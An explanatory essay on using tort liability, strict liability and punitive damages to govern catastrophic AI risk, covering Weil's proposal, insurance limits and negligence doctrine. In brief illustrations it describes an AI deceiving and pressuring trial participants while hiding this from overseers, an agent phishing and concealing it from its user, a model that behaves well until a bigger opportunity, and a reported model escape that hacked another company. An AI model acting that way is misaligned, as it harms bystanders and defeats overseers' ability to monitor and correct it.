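# Tort Liability as a Way to Govern Catastrophic AI Risk

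## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Tort liability for catastrophic AI risk is a proposal, mostly from American legal scholars, to control the most serious dangers of artificial intelligence through lawsuits for damages. Its leading advocate is Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York. Weil wants frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to pay for the harm their systems cause and, in some cases, for much larger harm that their systems could have caused but did not. The second demand is unusual. Weil makes it because the worst harms from AI would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so the prospect of an ordinary damages award does too little to deter developers from risking them.

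### Tort law

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue the person who did it. Suppose a driver looking at a phone hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. The police may fine the driver, but the fine goes to the state. The cyclist has to sue to recover her hospital bill and lost wages. A judge decides the questions of law in her case, such as what duty drivers owe to cyclists. A jury normally decides the questions of fact, which here are whether the driver breached that duty and how much money the injury is worth.

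Someone who sues a driver for negligence has to prove that the driver failed to take reasonable care. In deciding this, courts consider only a narrow range of the driver's choices. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, Weil imagines running someone over in his SUV. The court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others on the road.

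Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm he causes even if he was careful. A person who blasts rock with dynamite pays when the rubble hits a passer-by, and the owner of a pet tiger pays when it bites someone. American courts apply this rule to activities they judge "abnormally dangerous", meaning uncommon and capable of causing great harm to others even when done carefully. The rule makes the plaintiff's case easier to prove. It also gives the blaster a reason to consider whether to do the job at all, since he would have to pay for an accident however careful he was.

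A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which should in theory leave her as well off as if she had not been injured. A court may also award punitive damages to punish the defendant or deter similar conduct. Current American law allows punitive damages only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and the due process clause of the Constitution limits how far they may exceed the compensatory damages.

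### AI risk as an externality

Economists care more about what drivers do before an accident than about the cyclist's compensation. Someone deciding whether to drive or cycle to work weighs the petrol, time and exercise sensibly enough because they all affect her, but the danger her driving creates falls on other road users. This danger is an externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. If she expects to pay for any injury she causes, she internalises the cost and has a reason to put her phone away or leave the car at home.

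Weil applies the same reasoning to frontier AI. When a developer sells a customer access to a model, both expect to gain. But if the model then helps a terrorist build a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no part in the sale, and the price will not have reflected the danger to them. Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, similarly argues that organisations that build AI systems do not bear the costs of diffuse harm to society and have limited reason to install adequate safeguards. Developers already have some reason for caution, because they live in the world they might damage. In an April 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil grants that a developer who destroyed the world would die with it. But he says one's own death is a far smaller loss than eight billion deaths and the end of civilisation, and he wants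 the law to make developers account for the difference.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that lawsuits are a better way than a tax to address the harm AI companies impose on others. A tax would be hard to set because nobody can say with any confidence how much risk a given decision by an AI company adds, but an injury will often be traceable to a particular system and the company behind it. The opposite is true of carbon dioxide, for which the usual prescription is a tax. Economists can estimate the damage from one more ton of it, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station.

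That seems right for a weapons attack or a sabotaged power grid, but it fails for the slow damage to political institutions that Kolt has in mind. Weil concedes that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI systems spreading misinformation or interfering in an election.

### Harms too large to collect for

Strict liability and compensatory damages might be enough if every AI accident resembled a car crash. But in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the draft article that set out his scheme, Weil (2024) attributes most of the expected harm to catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He calls the risk of such a harm uninsurable, meaning that if it happened, no plaintiff could collect the damages from the company and its insurers. The term is a little misleading, because a shortage of insurance is only one of the obstacles he means.

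As the harm grows, the first obstacle is that developers and their insurers run out of money. Weil told AXRP that, as he understood it, current insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths (somewhat more at the lower figures that courts tend to use). In Weil's standard example, an AI system kills a million people. At the regulators' figure, those deaths come to $10 trillion, a thousand times the policy limit, so the judgment would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damages unpaid.

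Weil considers it an open question how large a harm must be before it is uninsurable. His article put the threshold at $1 trillion, a hundred times the $10 billion he gave in the interview. He would have courts start with a low threshold and let developers prove that it should be higher. A company that showed it could buy a $100 billion policy would pay compensatory damages for harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count as uninsurable.

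A catastrophe could also disable the legal system, leaving no court to hear the case or enforce a judgment even if the developer still had assets to seize. If humans went extinct, there would be no plaintiff or defendant either.

Larger insurance policies or richer companies increase the damages that can be paid, but they don't help if there are no working courts or if humanity is extinct. A scheme that imposes liability only after a catastrophe therefore cannot cover the whole range of harms, however well it handles insurance.

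### Weil's scheme

Weil proposes charging developers for uninsurable risk before a catastrophe happens. His framework combines strict liability, insurance requirements that scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of a talk he gave at Harvard that February.

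Under strict liability, the law would treat training and deploying advanced AI systems like blasting, so an injured person would not have to show what a more careful developer would have done. Compulsory insurance would also put an insurer's own money at risk. A developer that could neither buy insurance nor find the capital to insure itself could not deploy the system.

Weil explains the punitive damages with a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. Some participants suffer terrible side effects and sue. A solvent company can pay for their injuries. But the developer has released a system that deceives its overseers, and the developer probably could not have known beforehand that the deception would come to light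 over something as small as a drug trial. A system that behaved well until it had a larger opportunity might have done more harm than anyone could pay for.

Weil calls such a case a near miss, or a warning shot: a harm that is small enough to compensate but reveals a risk of a far larger one. The participants would receive compensation, plus punitive damages based on the probability and size of the catastrophe the developer risked. In the post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets out the calculation, which aims to make developers expect to pay out roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

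The proposal would apply even if the developer in the example was neither malicious nor reckless, so courts or legislatures would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil thinks state courts have the power to do this, but he would prefer an early statute. The scheme works through what developers expect to pay, so they need to expect the liability before they deploy.

### From draft to model bill

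Weil came to AI from climate law. According to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*, he learned during a summer research fellowship that non-lawyers were already discussing liability for AI risk without engaging with existing tort doctrine. The draft that followed is dated 13 January 2024. Besides the main scheme, it discussed several smaller changes to the law, including a broader view of which harms count as foreseeable, different damages for loss of life, and an AI safety fund that would take a share of punitive awards. Vox covered the draft for a general audience, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded Weil's further research.

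The article has since been retitled "Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence" and is forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, according to a citation in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan's piece, a long article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, disagrees with much of it.

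Others have taken up strict liability without the rest of the scheme. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill under which frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines such harm as 100 or more deaths, 500 or more serious injuries, $1 billion or more in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in a single event or over twelve months.

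The bill's threshold for "catastrophic" harm is lower than Weil's threshold for "uninsurable" harm. A hundred deaths, enough to meet the bill's threshold, come to $1 billion at $10 million each. That is a tenth of the largest policy Weil mentions, so the bill covers many harms that he would leave to compensatory damages. Because the bill takes effect only once harm reaches its threshold, it would not cover a near miss that killed twenty people and did no other damage, whatever the incident revealed about the system.

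### The alternatives, and who disagrees

The main alternative to liability is prescriptive regulation, which sets rules in advance for what developers must do or may not do. Safety rules require developers to follow particular practices, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Under licensing, a developer may not sell a model until a regulator approves it, as with new drugs in the United States. A ban forbids developing models beyond a certain level of capability.

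Weil wants liability at the centre of AI governance, with other policy instruments filling the gaps. His main reason is that nobody yet knows which steps would make a very capable system safe, so a regulator has no adequate list to impose, and the companies hold most of the expertise needed to develop one. He is firmer about pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, including tort law. He thinks any new regulatory statute should state expressly that it does not displace tort claims.

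Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would reverse Weil's order of priority. Their 2024 article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, treated tort law mostly as a gap-filler until meaningful administrative regulation arrived, and Weil wrote his "centerpiece" essay in reply. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, has changed his position since. In a September 2024 newspaper article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he said command-and-control rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and he now argues that regulation before the fact is urgent and that liability can even discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their own systems. He cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff as holding a broadly similar view.

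Scholars also disagree about whether liability should require fault. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, favors strict liability, as Weil does. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because he fears that a stricter rule would suppress the benefits AI models bring to people other than their developers. He says negligence has significantly more opponents than defenders, although most of the opponents' proposals predate today's general-purpose models. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, want different rules for different kinds of AI harm.

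Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a narrower position in a 2024 letter about a California bill. It accepted that a developer should be liable after a catastrophe has happened if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster. Weil objects both to relying on best practice and to waiting for a catastrophe.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas supports a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. He argues that it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms of AI are still new, and that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025) answers these arguments in *The Case for AI Liability*.

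## Why does liability deter less when the harm is too large to pay?

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay a court judgment in full, so even a very rich company is judgment-proof if the harm it causes is large enough. The standard analysis is Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000. He loses everything in both cases, so the other $70,000 has no effect on what he does.

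Shavell's business example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant even if the danger to others outweighs the benefit, because it weighs the benefit against a possible loss of only $100 million. Economists call this too much activity. Once the plant is running, the utility may also spend too little on safety, which economists call too little care.

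Suppose a company spends x on care, p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident, L is the harm an accident would do, and A is the company's assets, which are smaller than L. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L, the spending on care plus the expected harm. This is lowest when one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar. A strictly liable company that cares only about its average return instead minimises x + p(x)A, because it can't pay more than A. It stops spending when one more dollar reduces its own expected payment by one dollar, which is too early because A is smaller than L. L doesn't appear in the company's sum, so once the harm exceeds its assets, the company has no financial reason to care how large the excess is.

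### A one-in-a-thousand catastrophe

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $300 million precaution, perhaps some months of further testing, would halve that chance. The developer has $100 billion in assets and a $10 billion insurance policy, so plaintiffs could collect at most $110 billion.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain |
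|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | |
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected payment by developer and insurer | $110 million | $55 million | $55 million |

The precaution costs $300 million and spares society $500 million in expected harm, so the developer ought to take it. But the developer declines because it would gain at most $55 million. Its own share of the saving is $50 million, and it receives the other $5 million only if its insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium to match. A strictly liable developer would need to have $600 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

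A precaution that made the catastrophe smaller, rather than less likely, would be worth even less to the developer. Suppose the developer could reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion by keeping the ability to shut down every copy of the model. Expected harm would fall by $800 million, but the developer would gain nothing, because either judgment would bankrupt it.

The limit on what the developer can lose also affects whether it releases the model. Say the model is worth $400 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Releasing it costs society $1 billion in expected harm, or $800 million if the developer takes the precaution, so the model should not be released. But the developer releases it anyway, because its own expected loss is at most $110 million, less than the $400 million the model is worth to it.

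Shavell found that taking too little care is less of a problem under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, a precaution only lowers a company's chance of being liable, but under negligence it can remove the liability altogether. If courts treated the $300 million precaution as reasonable care, taking it would save the developer the whole $110 million of expected liability instead of half. That is still less than the precaution costs, but the developer would need $300 billion at stake, rather than $600 billion, for the saving to cover the cost.

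Shavell assumed for simplicity that care takes effort, not money. A later reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that strict liability can produce more care than a negligence rule if care costs money. A court can't take money that a company has already spent on safety, so a company that would lose everything in an accident gets a small discount on its precautions. The discount hardly matters when the odds of an accident are as long as 1 in 1,000, since it lowers the $600 billion in the example by about $300 million.

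### What developers stand to lose

Whether real developers resemble the one in the example depends on how much they are worth and how bad the accident is. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, takes a company's liquidation value as the limit and says that judgments above it "deter nothing". (Weil has by now moved from Touro to the University of Houston.)

Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, thinks this problem gets too much attention. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most he believes insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the money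 from investors, or might go bankrupt if investors lost confidence. The start-up figures have dated quickly. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, and Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* now describes a share offering by the company that could be the largest to date.

A $20 billion judgment is only a fiftieth of the harm in the example, so Trout's test cannot show that anyone would pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. But he has a good point about what companies care about. Shavell's model counts only a company's current assets, while a bankrupt company also loses its future profits. The shareholders of a company worth $2 trillion have far more than $600 billion at stake, so they would want the $300 million precaution. Their incentive weakens only as the harm grows past what the company is worth. Halving a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10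 trillion catastrophe (Weil's example of a million deaths) would be worth $5 billion to society and at most $1 billion to those shareholders.

Trout also doubts that money is what restrains the people in charge. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders matter at least as much as money. This is a change from his position a year earlier in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), where he based a proposal on what he called an "extreme judgment-proof problem".

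### Why insurers cannot make up the difference

Liability insurance increases the amount a court can collect, and an insurer can charge a careless developer more than a careful one. Insurance for the whole harm would in principle restore the missing incentive to take care. But developers may not want to buy it, because part of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne themselves. Shavell notes that if the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for such losses. For a developer with $100 billion that insured against a $1 trillion catastrophe, the share would be 90%. In Shavell's model, a company that cares only about its average return buys no cover at all, which is one reason some people want to make cover compulsory.

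The biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of insurance, according to George Lewin-Smith, who runs the British AI insurer Testudo and is quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. This broadly fits Shavell's reasoning, because a policy for a few billion protects money that a large developer would otherwise lose, and only coverage beyond what the company is worth is a bad bargain.

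Insurers have their own reason to refuse coverage, since they usually set premiums from past claims and no AI catastrophe has produced any. Weil does not think this should stop them. Underwriters covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses, and insurance pools formed under a 1957 law priced coverage for nuclear reactors before any had melted down. He suggests that insurers base AI premiums on what they can observe, such as training compute, safety test results and how the developer deploys the model, and charge extra for whatever remains unclear.

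That may work for moderate losses, but for a rare catastrophe, most of the premium depends on a probability that is unclear. If the yearly chance of a claim that exhausts a $10 billion policy is 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs $10 million a year just to cover its expected payments. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it needs $100,000. Trout notes that experts have reached little consensus on how likely AI catastrophes are. A few years without such a claim would not show which figure was closer, and by then the developer would be selling a different model.

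AI losses can also be hard to insure because many can occur at once. An insurer might sell $10 million policies to 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than twenty, so $200 million will nearly always cover them. But if all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model and a single fault would hit every one of them, the insurer would owe nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly cost would still be $100 million, but the insurer would need fifty times as much in reserve.

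AI Central's *The coverage gap* points out that businesses rely on a small number of models, chiefly those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims stemming from one AI provider's error. If each claim were for $400 million, the total would be $400 billion or $4 trillion.

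American property and casualty insurers could not pay for a loss as large as Covid-19's even if they pooled all their capital. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, a figure Weil uses to show how far a catastrophe could exceed private capital. Trout puts the insurers' combined surplus, the capital they hold beyond what they expect to owe, at around $1.1 trillion, and that money backs every car, home and business policy in the country.

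Weil has given two thresholds for uninsurable harm, $10 billion on AXRP and $1 trillion in his draft. Trout finds that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and that a company can get at most $20 billion of cover by combining several. Weil's $10 billion is therefore about right as a limit on cover. A $1 trillion policy would tie up nine-tenths of the industry's surplus for one customer, and nothing in the current market suggests that anyone could buy it. But Weil's definition also counts what the company itself can pay, so the threshold should vary by developer. A small start-up's threshold might be little more than its insurance cover, while Alphabet's might be several hundred billion dollars.

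Insurers are also judgment-proof in a sense. A company that has sold a $10 billion policy loses $10 billion whether the harm is $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no reason to charge for the difference. Weil accepts this. He expects competition to make premiums accurate for what he calls the "insurable layer", but says that for the most extreme risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

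### The market in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. A company whose chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice might be able to claim under its general liability policy, which covers injury to outsiders and damage to their property, because the policy did not exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout reports that brokers expected it to pay for most of the AI accidents seen so far.

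Silent cover, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, never offered much protection against a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one error. If a software company with a $5 million limit per claim leaks the data of 100,000 people and faces fifty lawsuits, the lawsuits count as one claim and its insurer pays $5 million in total.

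Insurers are moving to withdraw some of the silent cover. In November 2025 The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim connected with any use of AI. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central.

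In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts forms for most American commercial insurers, introduced standard wording for excluding AI harms. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three of these forms. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A narrower form excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, leaving physical harm covered. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

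Insurers do not have to use these forms, and Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) advised in April that many traditional policies still covered AI losses. But Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought AI exclusions for their general liability policies, and state regulators approved more than 80% of those requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which relayed a report in The Information. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. In July, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that she was seeing more and more of these filings (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so these counts do not show how many policies contain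 one.

New AI-specific policies fill part of the gap, but their limits are small. Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, covers model errors up to $50 million, Hindustan Times reports, which is 0.5% of Weil's $10 billion. Some of the new policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, according to Bloomberg Law. That exclusion could rule out most frontier models, since Anthropic says developers cannot fully control what a model produces.

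Lewin-Smith, who sells AI insurance, says cover in the billions for AI liabilities "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He gains from talk of a shortage, but buyers and brokers describe one too. Nick Studer, who heads the brokerage Marsh Risk, says there is too little capacity for every aspect of the risk, though he adds that this is changing. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence that insurance is scarce, because Anthropic is one of the few companies that would be trying to buy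 it.

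## When must an AI developer pay, and should fault matter?

Suppose a criminal uses a commercial AI model to attack a regional power company. The model finds a flaw in the company's software and writes the code to exploit it. The attack destroys several transformers and leaves two million people without electricity for four days. A man dies when his home ventilator stops, and a car factory loses four days of production. The criminal has no money, so the man's widow, the power company and the factory all sue the developer.

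Plaintiffs would rely mainly on negligence, which Ramakrishnan says is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Each plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss for which courts award damages.

### The negligence claim

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, according to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Judges make exceptions for policy reasons. They have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. But Florida's highest court decided in 2008 that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill people.

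A model that can attack a power grid can do great harm, as anthrax can, but most customers use it harmlessly, as most drivers use cars. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that liability should apply only to particular applications, not to the general-purpose models they are built on. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never pay for misuse, but he does not think the law is clear about how far their duty extends.

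If the judge finds a duty, the jury must decide whether the developer breached it. The widow would have a good case if the developer's software had flagged the criminal's account and nobody had looked at it. She could also argue that the developer should have taken another known precaution and given the model to power companies first, so they could find and repair the flaws in their own systems. Anthropic has released a powerful model this way, starting with organisations that run critical infrastructure.

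Now suppose the developer took every precaution anyone knew of, and the criminal got past the safeguards with a trick that no tester had seen. The widow can no longer point to anything a more careful developer would have done differently. In a similar example from Weil, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, hiding this from the user. The victims would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not have been one.

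The widow could argue instead that nobody should have built or released so dangerous a model. Weil thinks courts will ask only whether the company followed well-established safety practices, much as they ask whether a driver was texting and not whether he needed an SUV. Judges may keep the question narrow because they doubt their ability to weigh the value of a whole activity against its dangers, or because they think the legislature should decide. They also tend to accept risks that society accepts, such as those of ordinary driving.

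Causation has two parts. The widow must first show that the model made a difference. It made no difference if the criminal could have succeeded alone or with a rival's model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may have a record of what the criminal asked. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the criminal can run a copy privately and leave the developer no record.

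The widow must then show that the developer's carelessness made a difference. If the developer did too little testing, she must prove that more testing would have led it to withhold or fix the model before it helped a criminal. Weil has argued that this will often be impossible because nobody can trace the cause of a failure through the inside of a model. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when the evidence of negligence is strong. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, but the court ordered full damages. A court could be similarly lenient with the widow if the developer had ignored a warning about the criminal's account, but she would still have to prove negligence first.

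Under the older Restatement (Second), a developer that was careless about hackers can't escape liability for the blackout by arguing that the criminal caused it. The rule is that someone else's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it made that crime likely. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable even if terrorists used a modified copy of its open-weight model to build a biological weapon.

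Even if all three plaintiffs prove negligence, only two are likely to be paid. The widow can recover for her husband's death and the power company for its transformers. The factory lost only money, and courts generally refuse to compensate financial loss unless it results from injury to the plaintiff's own body or property. If the blackout had wrecked the factory's machines, it could claim for the machines and for the business it lost because of that damage.

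Much of the cost of a long blackout is lost business of this kind. Even a developer with unlimited money would therefore pay for only part of the harm, and replacing negligence with strict liability would not by itself change that. Ramakrishnan wants courts to let people recover purely financial losses when a negligently released model commits something like fraud, but he does not propose a general duty to protect people from financial loss.

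### Products and dangerous activities

The plaintiffs might also sue under products liability, which makes sellers and distributors pay for injuries caused by defective products. In California, a plaintiff who proves that a product's design was a substantial factor in her injury wins unless the defendant proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. This rule would help the widow because the developer would have to justify the model's design.

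Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. A California trial court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but a Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app was one. Even if an AI model is a product, the failure may not lie in its design. For example, if the developer's employees ignored a warning about a criminal, a different model would not have solved the problem.

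Products liability also applies only to products that someone sells or distributes, so it excludes a model stolen from the developer or one that the developer uses only internally. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan uses the incident to show that harm can come from internal use, where negligence applies but products liability does not.

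The third possibility is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the rule for blasting. The Restatement (Third) has a two-part test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. (The Restatement (Second) treats common use as one of six factors for the court to weigh.)

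The attack on the grid fits the first part badly because it depended on a criminal. Courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, reasoning that the danger of a gun comes from its misuse, not its sale. A model that attacked the grid without human direction would fit better. But the second part of the test becomes harder to meet as more companies build models with the same abilities. A legislature could simply declare that the rule applies, which is one reason to expect that strict liability for frontier AI, if it comes at all, will come from a statute.

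### The chatbot cases

The first major group of lawsuits over general-purpose AI models is mostly about chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a claim. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or caused the boy's death.

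The family of Adam Raine, another teenage boy, sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. It also alleges that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model early to beat a Google launch by one day, squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. OpenAI answered in November that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps to make it safe, and it pointed to the boy's existing mental illness. These filings don't decide the case, but they show the parties preparing to argue about breach and causation as they would in any negligence case.

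*First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed that December, is closer to the widow's suit. It concerns a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his delusions about her. The mother was a bystander, as most victims of a catastrophe would be. Even so, courts could decide all three cases for the plaintiffs without ruling on what a developer owes to millions of strangers when a criminal misuses its model. The plaintiffs in each case also have a single death to explain and a record of conversations with the chatbot. *Garcia* makes it easier to argue that a chatbot is a product, but does not establish that a model is defective because it can help someone attack a power grid.

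### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the widow would not have to identify a precaution the developer missed. Weil thinks this would also make developers safer. A negligence rule gives them a reason to adopt established safety practices, but nobody has established how to make very capable systems safe. If a developer has to pay no matter how careful it was, it has a reason to look for new precautions, such as a different system design or more research into how models work. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts, which would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

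Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 million and benefit nobody else. After every reasonable precaution, it still has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm to others is $100 million. Suppose also that courts would award the full $10 billion and the developer could pay it. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing because it was careful, so it releases the model and makes $50 million. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $100 million in damages, so it does not release the model.

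Weil thinks this matters most for people who have no dealings with the developer. Customers worried about a model can switch to a competitor, which gives the developer some reason to protect them, but the man on the ventilator had no such influence over the developer.

### Benefits the developer is not paid for

Ramakrishnan objects that developers do not collect all the benefits of their models, so charging them for all the harm is inefficient. Suppose the model in the example also gives other people $80 million in benefits that the developer is not paid for, perhaps because programmers use it to make software safer for everyone. The total benefit is now $130 million and the expected harm is $100 million, so the developer ought to release the model. Under strict liability the developer would still refuse, because it would earn $50 million and expect to pay $100 million.

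He thinks the problem is worst for misuse. A model might teach a beginner to program so well that he learns to hack into a cryptocurrency account and empty it. Another might send email so efficiently that a criminal can use it to spread malicious software to many more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, even though the models only taught programming and sent email. Developers could respond by making models less useful. If a company had to pay whenever someone harmed himself using its model's information about safe doses of a medicine, it might train the model to avoid the subject, even though most people who ask have good reasons.

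A narrower rule would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and not for capabilities such as sending email. But Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. An AI system that can carry out a whole attack on a power grid is clearly dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in software, whether complicated or simple, is useful to both attackers and defenders. He thinks the only sensible way to separate these capabilities is to ask how much risk each creates and whether there is a good reason to release it, which is what a court does in a negligence case.

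This is a good objection to a rule based on capabilities, but a legislature could base the rule on the size of the harm, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does. Under that bill, the developer would not be strictly liable for the stolen cryptocurrency unless the theft was part of a much larger harm. But the objection about benefits still applies under such a threshold. A model that prevents many attacks on power grids might also enable one, and its developer would pay for that attack without being paid for the ones the model prevented.

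Weil would use grants, tax credits and prizes to compensate developers for benefits they aren't paid for. Shavell has made the same argument for strict liability in general. In the example, an $80 million subsidy for releasing the model would bring the developer's income to $130 million, enough to cover the $100 million it expects to pay in damages. Weil points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. He also thinks that developers would often respond to strict liability by making their models safer without making them much less useful.

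Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for releasing a model does not affect what the developer lets the model do. Suppose that letting the model look for flaws in software would earn the developer $2 million, give other people $20 million of benefits and add $10 million to the expected harm. Society would gain $12 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $8 million, so it would turn the feature off and still collect its $80 million subsidy for releasing the model. Only a subsidy for that feature would change that decision, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will create thousands of such subsidies or that any agency could administer them.

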